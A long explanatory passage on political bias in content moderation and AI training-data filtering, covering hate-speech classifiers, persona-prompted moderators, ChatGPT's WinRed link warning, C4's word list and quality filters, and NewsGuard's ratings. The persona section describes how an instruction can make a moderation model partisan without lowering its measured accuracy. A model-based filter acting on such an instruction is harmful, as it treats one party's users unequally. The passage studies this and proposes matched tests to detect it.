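A fixed threshold does not guarantee equal treatment either, because a classifier that gives lower scores to insults against one group will let more of them through. Fasching and Lelkes inferred that OpenAI's moderation service flags text at a score of about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63, whatever the group. In the general models, the threshold itself varied by group. The researchers asked each model for a score and a yes-or-no answer, then estimated the score at which the answer changed from "no" to "yes". For Mistral Large, this was around 0.4 for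 Christians and woke people and around 0.5 for Asians.

The study shows that the systems disagree, but it can't show which of them is right because it has no human ratings for comparison. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech* reports that the researchers are now comparing the results with people's judgments. Human ratings would help, although annotators' own politics can affect what they find offensive.

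### Models with a political persona

The systems in these tests got their leanings from training, but a developer can also change a model's standard by telling it to play a character. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) gave six models short descriptions of invented people and had them answer the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire on economic and social attitudes. They selected the descriptions that produced the most extreme answers from a pool of 200,000 and told the models to judge hateful content in those roles.

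Assigning a persona barely changed overall accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese model, was right about 80.8% of general hate speech examples without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. But the personas differed in how readily they called something hateful. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B labeled 36.7% of the examples as hate speech with economically left-wing and socially libertarian personas, and 31.5% with right-wing authoritarian ones. A developer who checked only accuracy would miss this difference because the stricter personas caught more hate speech but also flagged more harmless text.

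The researchers then used 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups, all of which the original annotators had labeled hateful. The table shows how often three models agreed that posts against each party were hateful:

| Model | Target of the post | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% |
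| Qwen2.5-32B | Democrats | 49.8% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Republicans | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest of the three models, left-wing personas were stricter about attacks on every political group in the data, including both parties. In the other two models, left-wing personas were stricter about attacks on Democrats, liberals and communists, and right-wing personas were stricter about attacks on Republicans and conservatives. This tendency to protect their own side was strongest in Llama-3.1-70B.

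This difference isn't visible in the combined figures. Across all targets, Llama-3.1-70B flagged 62.8% of posts with left-wing personas and 50.5% with right-wing ones, which could also be mistaken for a general shift. Judging by the figures for each target, more than half of the posts attacked left-wing groups. If more of the posts had attacked Republicans, the right-wing personas could have looked stricter.

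Civelli and colleagues suggest that larger models take on a political identity more fully. They tested only one small model on these posts, and Qwen belongs to a different family, so the evidence about size comes mainly from the two Llama models. The personas were also invented and deliberately extreme. The experiment shows that an instruction can make a model partisan. It does not show which side a model favors without one, or how models rate right-leaning news outlets, which is a separate task.

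With instruction-based tools such as Llama Guard, whoever writes the instruction could make the filter favor one party without lowering its measured accuracy. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) calls for neutral arbiters to oversee high-stakes moderation, but the parties would first have to agree on who is neutral. An easier safeguard is to run the same instruction on matched attacks against each party and compare how many the model flags.

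### Should politics be protected like race or religion?

Many definitions of hate speech cover only attacks based on certain protected characteristics. The definition Fasching and Lelkes use lists race, ethnicity, gender and sexual orientation as examples. Under a definition that leaves out politics, an insult against Republicans isn't hate speech, even if it is rude or threatening.

The argument for leaving political groups off the list of protected groups is that parties seek power, and people need to be able to criticize them and their supporters harshly. "Republicans are wrecking the economy" and "Democrats are soft on crime" are hostile generalizations about a group, but also ordinary campaign claims. People can also change their party, unlike their race.

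Most lists of protected characteristics include religion, even though people can change their religion as well as their political affiliation. Rozado describes both as partly chosen. He considers it a slippery slope for AI systems to treat people differently on either basis and thinks that doing so is usually contrary to liberal democratic values. *Spiral of Silence* (Bao and Liu, 2025) draws on political science research that treats party loyalty as a social identity, which leads people to dislike the other side even when they do not disagree about policy. If that is right, an insult against "Republicans" may have little to do with their policies.

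If political affiliation is not a protected characteristic, a developer should train the classifier to give insults against either party a low hate score, and can leave threats and harassment to other categories. The low ranking Rozado found for both parties would then be the intended result.

If politics is treated as a protected category, both parties' scores should rise toward those for race and religion. The developer then needs training examples that separate contempt for a party's members from criticism of what the party does, and annotators may disagree about the difference. Someone must also decide which political groups count. Fasching and Lelkes's list includes anti-vaxxers and white nationalists, and few people who want protection for Republicans and Democrats would extend it to white nationalists.

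Rozado's argument can also support a stricter rule, under which the name of the group should not affect the score. A filter would then have to treat "wealthy people are disgusting" and "disabled people are disgusting" alike, removing both or keeping both. Critics can reply that the second sentence does more harm because disabled people are more vulnerable. The dispute is partly about whether a filter should score only the words or also their likely effect.

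None of these positions justifies scoring an insult against Democrats higher than the same insult against Republicans. The gap Rozado found between the parties is therefore a fault under any of them, though the low scores for both parties may not be a fault.

### WinRed, ActBlue and a warning about links

A system can also treat parties differently without judging anyone's words. In March 2026, ChatGPT warned users that links to WinRed, the main Republican fundraising platform, might be unsafe. According to the machine-written summary in the OECD's *ChatGPT Flags Republican Fundraising Links as Unsafe, Raising Bias Concerns*, similar links to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, did not trigger the warning. OpenAI attributed the problem to a technical glitch.

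The OECD entry classifies the event as direct harm and refers to the right to fair political participation. It doesn't report how many links people tried, so some ActBlue links could have triggered the warning too. It also doesn't estimate lost donations. Still, a safety warning on a donation page could easily put off a donor, and this one appeared in an election year.

A link check that OpenAI had described two months earlier, in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), may help explain what happened. The check is meant to stop attackers from hiding a user's private information inside a web address. A separate crawler, with no access to conversations, builds an index of public web addresses. If the exact address is in the index, ChatGPT can load it automatically. Otherwise, it may look for another website or show a warning headed "Check this link is safe". OpenAI chose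 this method over a list of trusted websites partly because a trusted site can redirect users elsewhere.

If this check produced the WinRed warnings, the cause could have been gaps in the index. Fundraising links often contain codes for a particular campaign or email, so a working donation page can have an address the crawler has never seen. If the index covered ActBlue better than WinRed, a rule that ignores politics would warn people about Republican links more often. This would fit OpenAI's description of a glitch, but it is a guess, because the OECD summary does not identify the fault. A substitution test would have to compare WinRed and ActBlue links that are both in the index or both missing from it.

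WinRed had been part of a similar dispute the year before. In August 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission asked Google why Gmail was reportedly blocking Republican fundraising emails but not Democratic ones. The complaint drew on a memo from Targeted Victory, a consulting firm with Republican clients. Krebs on Security (2025), a security news site, asked companies that track spam what they saw. These companies use spam traps, email addresses that nobody uses to sign up for anything, so a sender who reaches one has probably bought or harvested its mailing list.

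WinRed's emails hit one company's spam traps far more often than ActBlue's did, and a second company reported the same pattern. This evidence, which doesn't come from the disputed filter, supports the view that WinRed's emailing habits, rather than its politics, got its messages blocked. But the reports compare the number of hits, not the share of each platform's emails that hit a trap, and a platform that sends more email will tend to hit more traps. The evidence also doesn't rule out that Gmail treated the two platforms unequally as well.

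In a May 2026 letter, the Republican congressman Michael Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer asked seven AI companies to commit in writing not to rank down official campaign websites when they answer political questions (Office of Rep. Lawler, 2026). This commitment would treat both parties alike, but it would also exempt campaigns from quality rules that other websites have to meet.

### How removing only toxic posts can shift the political mix

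Moderation could change which political side posts more, even if a filter treats both sides alike and their supporters break the rules equally often. Bao and Liu show this with a mathematical model of a social media platform, but they did not test the model on data from a real platform.

In the model, each user belongs to either a larger or a smaller political group and is by nature either toxic or civil. Each user can write one post. The platform removes some or all toxic posts, never removes civil ones, and ignores users' politics. Every remaining post reaches the same share of readers, and that share grows when there are fewer posts. Readers dislike toxic posts and posts from the other political group. Users are more likely to post when they expect likes and less likely when they expect dislikes.

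The effect depends on how much weight readers give to politics rather than toxicity. Bao and Liu call this weight α, and it runs from 0 to 1. In their model, a civil post gets a like from half of the readers on its own side and a dislike from a quarter of them. If a dislike hurts as much as a like helps, each of these readers is worth 0.25 to the writer on average, and each reader on the other side is worth 0.25 − α. The average over all readers is therefore

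0.25 − α × (share of readers on the other side).

Suppose the groups make up 60% and 40% of users, and α is 0.5. A civil writer from the larger group expects a net gain of 0.05 per reader (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.4), while one from the smaller group expects a net loss of 0.05 per reader (0.25 − 0.5 × 0.6). When the platform removes toxic posts, civil posts from both groups reach more people. The extra readers encourage writers in the larger group and discourage those in the smaller group.

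On this platform, removing toxic posts encourages civil writers in one political group and discourages those in the other when α, which measures how much readers care about politics, is between about 0.42 and 0.63. Removal encourages civil writers in both groups when α is lower and discourages them in both when it is higher. In general, the range runs from (2 + ω) / [(1 + 2δ)(1 − ω)] to (2 + ω) / [(1 − 2δ)(1 − ω)], where δ is how far the larger group's share exceeds one half, and ω, between −1 and 0, is the value of a dislike to a writer when a like is worth 1.

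The model predicts the direction of the change, but the change can be small. Suppose 20% of users in each group are toxic and the platform goes from removing no toxic posts to removing all of them. In the model's solution for the 60–40 platform, the share of civil users who post rises from 51.3% to 51.5% in the larger group and falls from 48.7% to 48.5% in the smaller one. On a platform split 90 to 10, where readers care only about politics, the share in the smaller group falls from 34.3% to 31.0%.

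Bao and Liu argue that people may mistake this kind of self-censorship for biased moderation. A substitution test would not detect the self-censorship, because the filter gives both sides' posts the same scores. Comparing how many posts the platform removed from each side would not detect it either, because the platform cannot remove posts that people never wrote.

The result depends on several simplifications. Real classifiers remove some civil posts, and people who write toxic posts can change their behavior when a platform enforces its rules. Real platforms also don't show every post to the same mix of readers. Bao and Liu extend the model to personalized feeds. Showing users more posts from their own side protects writers in the smaller group from hostile readers, but it also shrinks their audience and can bring back toxic posts within each group.

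## The C4 dataset: word lists and quality filters on training text

AI developers filter training text with tools similar to the moderation filters that hide posts on a single website, but the pages they remove are left out of everything their model learns. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is useful for studying this effect because outsiders have compared it with the pages its makers left out. Google researchers assembled it from English web pages to train a language model called T5, which they described in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). Many later models were also trained on it.

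### One listed word removes the page

The researchers started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They dropped lines that didn't end in a punctuation mark, very short pages, and pages with placeholder text or curly brackets, a sign of computer code. They also removed every page containing any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words". The list's original purpose was to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, where a match removed only one suggestion rather than a whole page.

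Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published versions of C4 with and without the word-list filter. The other rules left 395 million documents, and the word list cut that to 365 million. It removed 8% of the documents but 21% of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. Because a single match is enough to remove a page, longer texts are more likely to be removed. If one word in 10,000 were on the list, scattered at random, the rule would remove about 4% of 400-word pages and nearly every full-length book.

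Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than pages that mentioned a race or ethnic group. The researchers read a small random sample of removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage or dating.

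The list also removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic Americans, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white Americans. These figures depend on another classifier, which learned dialects from 60 million tweets and census data on race. If listed words were more common in tweets from Black neighborhoods, the classifier may have learned to treat those words as a sign of African American English. Part of the 42% could then be circular, because the same words would cause a document to be both labeled African American English and removed.

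African American English makes up 0.07% of the documents in the finished dataset. Based on the removal rates, its share would have been about 0.11% without the word list. The list made the shortage worse, but most of it came from earlier cleaning steps or from the web crawl itself.

Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to filter web text. But one advantage of a list over the filters that came next is that anyone can read it and object to a particular word.

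### Text that resembles a reference set

The second kind of filter looks for good text instead of bad words. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the standard method. A developer picks a reference set of text considered high quality and trains a classifier to tell it apart from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring share.

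OpenAI filtered web text this way for GPT-3, its 2020 model. The reference set consisted of Wikipedia, books and web pages whose links had received at least three upvotes on the forum site Reddit. Reddit's voters helped define good writing for GPT-3 without being asked to. In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male, and 43% identified as liberal and 19% as conservative.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter from OpenAI's description. Their classifier gives each word a weight, adds up the weights on a page, and converts the total into a probability that the page comes from the reference set rather than the general web. That probability is the page's quality score.

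They then scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers, whose locations they could match with census data. The study found that quality filters favor text from wealthy, educated, urban areas and from larger schools. With the other factors held constant, a school in an entirely urban county scored about 7 percentage points above one in an entirely rural county. Doubling local home values added 1 point. Schools in Democratic-leaning counties also tended to score higher, but the urban-rural difference could explain this simple correlation.

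These effects are modest and together explain 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made a much larger difference. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower. Some of the difference between rich and poor areas may therefore come from students' choices of topic and style.

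The filter's scores had little relation to other measures of quality. Articles from news outlets with good and bad records for accuracy got similar scores. Plays and poetry by Pulitzer Prize winners scored below amateur fan fiction. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

The newspapers all used the same website template, and student journalism may not be typical of the web. The study compares scores, so it does not show how many of the articles OpenAI's filter would have removed.

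### What filtering gains and costs

Unfiltered web text contains a lot of spam and abuse, and models can learn to reproduce both. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023), researchers trained 28 models of the same size on different versions of C4 and another dataset, the Pile. Their C4 had not gone through the word list. For toxicity they used Perspective scores, and for quality they used a Google classifier that compares pages with Wikipedia, books and selected websites. The table shows some of their results for C4:

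| Filter | Text remaining | Change in question-answering performance |
|---|---|---|
| Remove text with toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Remove text with toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Remove text with toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Remove the least toxic text | 92% | +1.7% |
| Remove low-quality text, mildest threshold | 91% | +2.5% |
| Remove low-quality text, strictest threshold | 46% | +0.7% |
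| Remove the highest-quality text | 73% | −3.1% |

Stricter toxicity filters produced models that wrote less toxic text but were worse at recognizing it. A model trained on few insults is less likely to write one, but it also has fewer examples from which to learn to recognize them. A company might accept that loss in a children's chatbot but should not in a moderation tool. The models best at recognizing toxicity came from the opposite filter, which removed the least toxic pages.

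The quality filter improved most results, including how well models recognized toxicity, but models trained on the filtered text also wrote more toxic text. One possible reason is that books get high quality scores and contain a lot of profanity and sexual content.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that the stricter toxicity filters may have hurt question answering partly by leaving less text to learn from. This is probably not the whole explanation, because removing the least toxic 8% improved performance while removing the most toxic 5% lowered it slightly. The models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards, and Mohri and colleagues have since found that larger models can do better without quality filters. The study used Perspective both to filter the text and to measure much of the toxic output, which can hide Perspective's errors.

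### Language models now do much of the scoring

C4's simpler rules have outlasted its word list. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) tested those rules for a widely used web collection and adopted several, such as the ones against curly brackets and very short pages, but rejected the punctuation rule because it removed too much text.

For quality, many developers now work as Meituan did, training a small classifier to copy a large language model's scores for a sample of pages. FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, helped to popularize this method. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, reprint the prompt that its makers gave to Meta's Llama 3. It asks how useful a page would be for teaching children "from primary school to grade school levels" and awards up to five points:

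- one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements
- a second for material that touches on education but may be superficial or badly organized
- a third for a coherent page that introduces key ideas from school curricula
- a fourth for something like a textbook chapter, clear and not too advanced for grade school
- a fifth for a page perfectly suited to teaching children, with nothing complex or off topic

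The usual threshold is 3. The prompt has no criterion for accuracy. An expert article can lose points for being too difficult, and a careful report of a council meeting may earn few points because it isn't teaching material.

The standard depends on the prompt. *Gaperon* (2025) presents a family of French and English models whose developers wrote a prompt covering accuracy, clarity, grammar, depth and usefulness to a general audience. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) describes a small model that scores pages on ten criteria and keeps those with an average above 8.5. In a small test, 80 billion tokens selected this way gave better results than the original 100 billion, with half as many training steps.

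The same scoring model can set the standard in several languages. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B rated the educational value and toxicity of 700,000 Portuguese pages for *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) and 320,000 Hindi pages for *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026). The finished Portuguese collection has 372 million documents, more than 500 for every page that Qwen rated.

Some current filters do not copy a language model. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, describes one of the most openly documented models. Its developers use small, fast classifiers to sort web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. They also repeat better-rated pages between two and seven times in the training text, so a page's score can determine its weight in training as well as whether it is kept. To detect toxicity, *The Common Pile v0.1* uses two small classifiers trained, like Detoxify, on data that Jigsaw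 released.

Some developers explicitly filter for politics. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), about the Swiss model Apertus, lists "ideological-sensitivity filtering" among the checks on its fine-tuning data, the example conversations that teach a model how to respond. Volunteers labeled a sample, which the developers used to compare several classifiers. They then used the best one, based on a Qwen model, to label the full dataset.

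### What recent audits find

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested how much writing style affects the new quality scores. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without adding any facts, then scored both versions with three classifiers. Average scores rose with all three, and about 5% to 7% of the pages, depending on the classifier, went from rejected to accepted at a threshold of 3. A review of chocolate tea rose from 0.52 to 2.76, just short of the threshold, though it was no more educational.

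The prompt partly explains this, since it rewards clear, organized writing. But Llama also scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points higher than three students did using the same prompt. The researchers had picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on typical pages.

Benchmark results are the main evidence that quality filters work. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* finds that text selected by common filters resembles the benchmarks, and *Gaperon* warns that some classifiers may also let more test questions into the training data. Some of the apparent gain from filtering could therefore come from better preparation for the tests.

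Safety classifiers can be very inaccurate too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) reports a check of one such classifier on the training data for Olmo 3. Of 975 documents it had labeled severely harmful, a second review confirmed only 2.7% and found 61% harmless. The mistakes included chemical safety sheets, source code and website ownership records. If a developer deleted everything with this label, most of the deleted pages would be harmless. The check covered only documents with high scores, so it did not measure how much harmful text the classifier had missed.

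For *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four training filters had flagged. C4's word list had flagged 77% of those that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. The paper does not report a similar gap for the classifier used in Dolma, an earlier training set from the Allen Institute. Because the set contains only flagged sentences, these percentages do not show what share of all writing about transgender people the list removes.

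Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The sample deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed, so 88.5% is not an error rate for ordinary web text.

The survey *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) compared harm filters with quality filters by counting mentions of well-known people in web text. C4's word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. A quality filter that favored pages like those popular on Reddit removed far more mentions of both groups, but the rate was higher for Western men (44.6%) than for Western women (33.1%). Under that filter, women's share of all mentions would rise from about 21% to 25%. Checking only the harm filter can therefore mislead about how the whole filtering process affects a group.

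### Left and right in the training text

If filters favor educated, urban writing, they might also tilt training text to the left. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used language models to label samples from six datasets. Most documents had no clear leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset:

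| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning document |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile | Main training of Pythia | 2.55 |
| RefinedWeb | Main training of Falcon 2 | 2.27 |
| Dolma 3 | Main training of Olmo 3 | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Later, more selective training of Olmo 3 | 1.66 |
| Example conversations | Fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 6.28 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | Fine-tuning of Olmo 3 | 4.46 |

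The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues consider the least curated, lean further left than the two more heavily filtered datasets. This is evidence that quality filters are not the main source of the tilt, but it is not proof, because the datasets draw on different sources and the study has no unfiltered web sample. The labeling models also missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

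The imbalance is largest in the fine-tuning data, where developers have the most control over each example, but only about 2% to 3% of those documents are political. Across eight policy issues, the positions in the training data correlated strongly with those the models expressed (0.88 on average, where 1 is a perfect match). Ceron and colleagues do not claim that one causes the other. Testing that would require retraining the same model on a different political mix.

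### Why an answer does not reveal the filter

Stranisci and Hardmeier searched 55 technical reports for descriptions of harm filters and found none for several well-known models, including GPT-4, Claude, Grok-2 and DeepSeek-V3. In its Gemini report, Google said only that it removes harmful content according to its own policies. They also found that developers had become less open over time. Even with the newer summaries from OpenAI and Google, outsiders lack the word lists, reference sets, scoring prompts and removed pages. Governments can also influence what developers exclude, as China does by restricting training sources.

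A user can't fill these gaps by questioning the model, because it has no record of pages missing from its training data and may have learned about their subjects from other pages. If it handles African American English badly, a filter may have removed examples, but the numbers for C4 suggest that the original crawl contained few to begin with. A refusal to discuss a political claim could come from fine-tuning or from a guardrail, a separate model that checks questions and answers while a chatbot is in use. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues found a sentence accusing Democrats of using asylum to gain voters that passed all four training filters and failed all three guardrails they tested.

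A chatbot that uses search may find and cite a page that its developer excluded from training. When an answer is based only on training, it usually has no citations to check.

Researchers can isolate a filter's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with the text the filter removes and one without it, as Longpre and colleagues did. With an open dataset, they can also read the removed text. ChatGPT users can do neither, because OpenAI has not published the removed pages or a version of the model trained on them.

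## NewsGuard: journalists who score news outlets

NewsGuard, a for-profit company in New York, publishes its criteria, names the journalists who apply them and asks an outlet for comment before marking it down. The owners of the pages that C4's word list removed had no such chance to object. Steven Brill, who founded Court TV, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the *Wall Street Journal*, started NewsGuard in 2018. According to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), its staff had rated 38,742 news sources by February 2026, including 12,765 websites. Readers see the scores through a browser extension, and advertisers buy the scores to keep their ads off sites that might embarrass them.

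### Nine criteria, pass or fail

A site that passes a criterion gets all of its points, and a site that fails gets none. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria*, last updated in April 2026, gives these weights:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or badly misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
| Corrects its errors | 12.5 |
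| Separates news from opinion and discloses any point of view | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses its owners and funding | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Says who is in charge and discloses their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers and gives contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard describes a site that scores below 60 as unreliable and tells readers to proceed with caution, or with "maximum caution" if the score is under 40. It calls a site with 60 to 74 points "credible with exceptions" and one with 75 to 99 "generally credible". The browser extension used to show only a green mark for 60 or more and a red one for anything lower. NewsGuard's *Note to Users* announced the switch to the exact score, which gives readers more information than a color.

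A criterion that doesn't apply counts as a pass, so a site without advertising gets the 7.5 points for labeling ads. An advocacy group's website can likewise get the 12.5 points for handling opinion if the group is open about its mission. The passengers' campaign that reported the bus fare vote accurately but quoted only opponents might therefore lose no points on that criterion. NewsGuard doesn't score satire sites or platforms that mainly host users' posts.

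An analyst first drafts a "Nutrition Label", a written explanation of how the site did on each criterion. If the site seems likely to fail any criterion, the analyst asks its owner for comment, and the label includes the reply. At least one senior editor and both chief executives review each label before publication. A publisher that still disagrees can file a complaint, which NewsGuard posts online, or change its practices and ask for a new review. NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings* reports that nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a higher score.

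Outlets' objections have exposed mistakes. Nieman Lab reported that NewsGuard revised its rating of the *Daily Mail*'s website after the paper objected, and conceded that "in some important respects their objections are right and we were wrong". In its label for the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, NewsGuard accused the site of publishing a false claim about a partnership between a voter registration group and the health records company Epic, and traced the claim to an April Fools' Day post by Epic. The Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* describes how its reporter produced two web pages supporting the original story. NewsGuard removed the example but did not admit an error, saying the example had never affected the score.

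Some criteria produce odd results even when analysts apply them correctly. To pass the corrections criterion, a site normally must publish at least one correction a year, so a small outlet that rarely makes mistakes can lose 12.5 points. NewsGuard considers it a weakness that professional outlets in dangerous countries lose 5 points for protecting their writers' names. It also accepts that pass-or-fail scoring is less precise than partial credit, but considers partial credit unworkable across thousands of sites.

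### What two failures cost

The Free Beacon fails two criteria. It names its owner only on its terms of service page, and it doesn't tell readers that it has a conservative perspective. Its score is therefore 100 − 7.5 − 12.5 = 80, which NewsGuard classes as "generally credible".

The two criteria worth the most points are false content (22) and responsible reporting (18). A site that fails only these two scores 60 out of 100, which is exactly the cut-off, so no site can become "unreliable" by failing only two criteria. NewsGuard lists failure on false content as a reason to fail a site on responsible reporting too. A site could publish enough falsehoods to show "a clear disregard for factual accuracy" and still count as credible with exceptions if it passed everything else. This is probably rare, because such a site is also likely to leave false claims uncorrected, and failing on corrections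 would lower its score to 47.5.

A site can also fall below 60 while passing the two most heavily weighted criteria. If it fails on corrections, opinion, headlines and ownership, it scores 57.5. The table shows what would happen to the same sites under two invented sets of weights. The first weights every criterion equally. The second stresses accuracy, with 30 points for false content, 20 for responsible reporting, 10 each for corrections, opinion and headlines, and 5 for each of the rest.

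| Criteria the site fails | NewsGuard's weights | Equal weights | Weights that stress accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion, ownership (the Free Beacon) | 80 | 77.8 | 85 |
| False content, responsible reporting | 60 | 77.8 | 50 |
| Corrections, opinion, headlines, ownership | 57.5 | 55.6 | 65 |

With NewsGuard's weights, the site that publishes falsehoods narrowly passes and the site with poor habits narrowly fails. The weights that stress accuracy reverse both verdicts without changing any analyst's findings. Someone who wants a score to predict whether the next article will be true would probably choose those weights, but one could defend equal weights if the aim is to get outlets to show readers how they work.

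### How far rating services agree

Misinformation researchers often use Media Bias/Fact Check instead, partly because its ratings are free to read. Dave Van Zandt founded the website in 2015. It gives each outlet a label for political leaning and a rating for factual reporting from "very low" to "very high".

Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023) and found that they generally correlated highly. They then combined the ratings into a single set covering 11,520 websites. Complexity Science Hub's *NewsGuard study finds no bias against conservative news outlets* presents research from January 2025 and describes it as adding to Lin's finding that NewsGuard's scores align with other ratings.

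This correlation is good evidence that NewsGuard's scores don't just reflect one company's opinion. It is weaker evidence for any particular cut-off, because it shows only that services tend to rank outlets in a similar order. If one service scores every outlet 15 points lower than another, their scores correlate perfectly, but an outlet that gets 70 from the more generous service gets 55 from the stricter one and falls below a cut-off of 60.

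Agreement between the services also doesn't rule out a shared bias. If they all took 15 points off right-leaning outlets, their scores would still correlate highly. Experts who learned the same professional norms may all notice certain faults and overlook others.

### Scores on the left and the right

Right-leaning outlets score lower on average. The Media Research Center, a conservative group, examined 55 news sites in December 2021 and found an average score of 66 for right-leaning outlets and 93 for liberal ones, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. The 27-point gap is slightly more than an outlet loses for failing on both corrections and opinion. The right-leaning average was still above the cut-off.

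Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna also found lower scores for right-leaning sources in the United States, but they do not think NewsGuard is inherently biased. One of them, Lühring, says that small, highly partisan sites often lack the editorial practices and transparency that NewsGuard rewards. If that is the reason, the gap should be smaller among outlets of similar size and type.

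NewsGuard points to pairs of outlets in which the conservative one scores higher. Fox News scores 20 points above the left-leaning MSNBC, the conservative Washington Examiner scores above the liberal Daily Beast, and the conservative Daily Caller scores above the liberal Daily Kos. These examples show that NewsGuard doesn't always score left-leaning outlets higher. But NewsGuard chose the pairs, so they can't show how often its analysts take points from a conservative outlet for something they would excuse in a liberal one.

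The averages show an unequal outcome, which could come from differences in the outlets' conduct, in the analysts' judgment, or both. Lühring says these sites are objectively less trustworthy by NewsGuard's criteria, but critics dispute those criteria and how analysts apply them. A better test would give analysts matched articles with the outlets' names swapped, as in the substitution tests of moderation filters. That would be hard to do for entire outlets, since analysts would recognize many of them.

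NewsGuard calls its criteria apolitical and points out that there is no liberal or conservative way to correct an error. That is a good defense of the criteria on corrections, advertising and bylines, but it is less convincing for the criterion on opinion, under which a site can fail for "clearly one-sided story selection" if it does not disclose its perspective. An analyst has to decide what a balanced selection would look like, and people tend not to notice a slant they share. This criterion also makes the reliability score partly a measure of undisclosed slant, so a site with accurate stories can lose 12.5 points for not disclosing its perspective.

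The Free Beacon argues that the staff's politics make this worse. It counted 20 NewsGuard executives and advisers who gave to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and 6 who gave to Republicans. It notes that Brill suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a hoax. The donations are a reason to check the ratings for bias, but they don't show that the ratings are biased.

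### From advertisers to chatbots

In February 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, NewsGuard began offering its ratings to AI companies in machine-readable form. It suggested that developers use them in supervised learning, which trains a model on labeled examples, to teach the model which sources to trust. Developers could also use such scores to filter training text or rank search results.

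It isn't clear that any developer has done this with the full set of ratings. NewsGuard advertises that "top AI companies" use its data. But its chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, told the Free Beacon in 2026 that AI companies do not license its ratings of domestic news sites. They use only a product called FailSafe for AI, which covers Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. FailSafe contains NewsGuard data, so both statements can be true. Anthropic and Microsoft said they don't train models on NewsGuard's data, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond to the Free Beacon's questions.

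In May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension, which costs $4.95 a month, now shows a score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. OpenAI and Google have not built these scores into their chatbots, and the extension does not affect which sources the chatbots choose. In NewsGuard's example, ChatGPT answered a question about border crossings in Ukraine with a link to TASS, the Russian state news agency, and the extension displayed TASS's score of 15.

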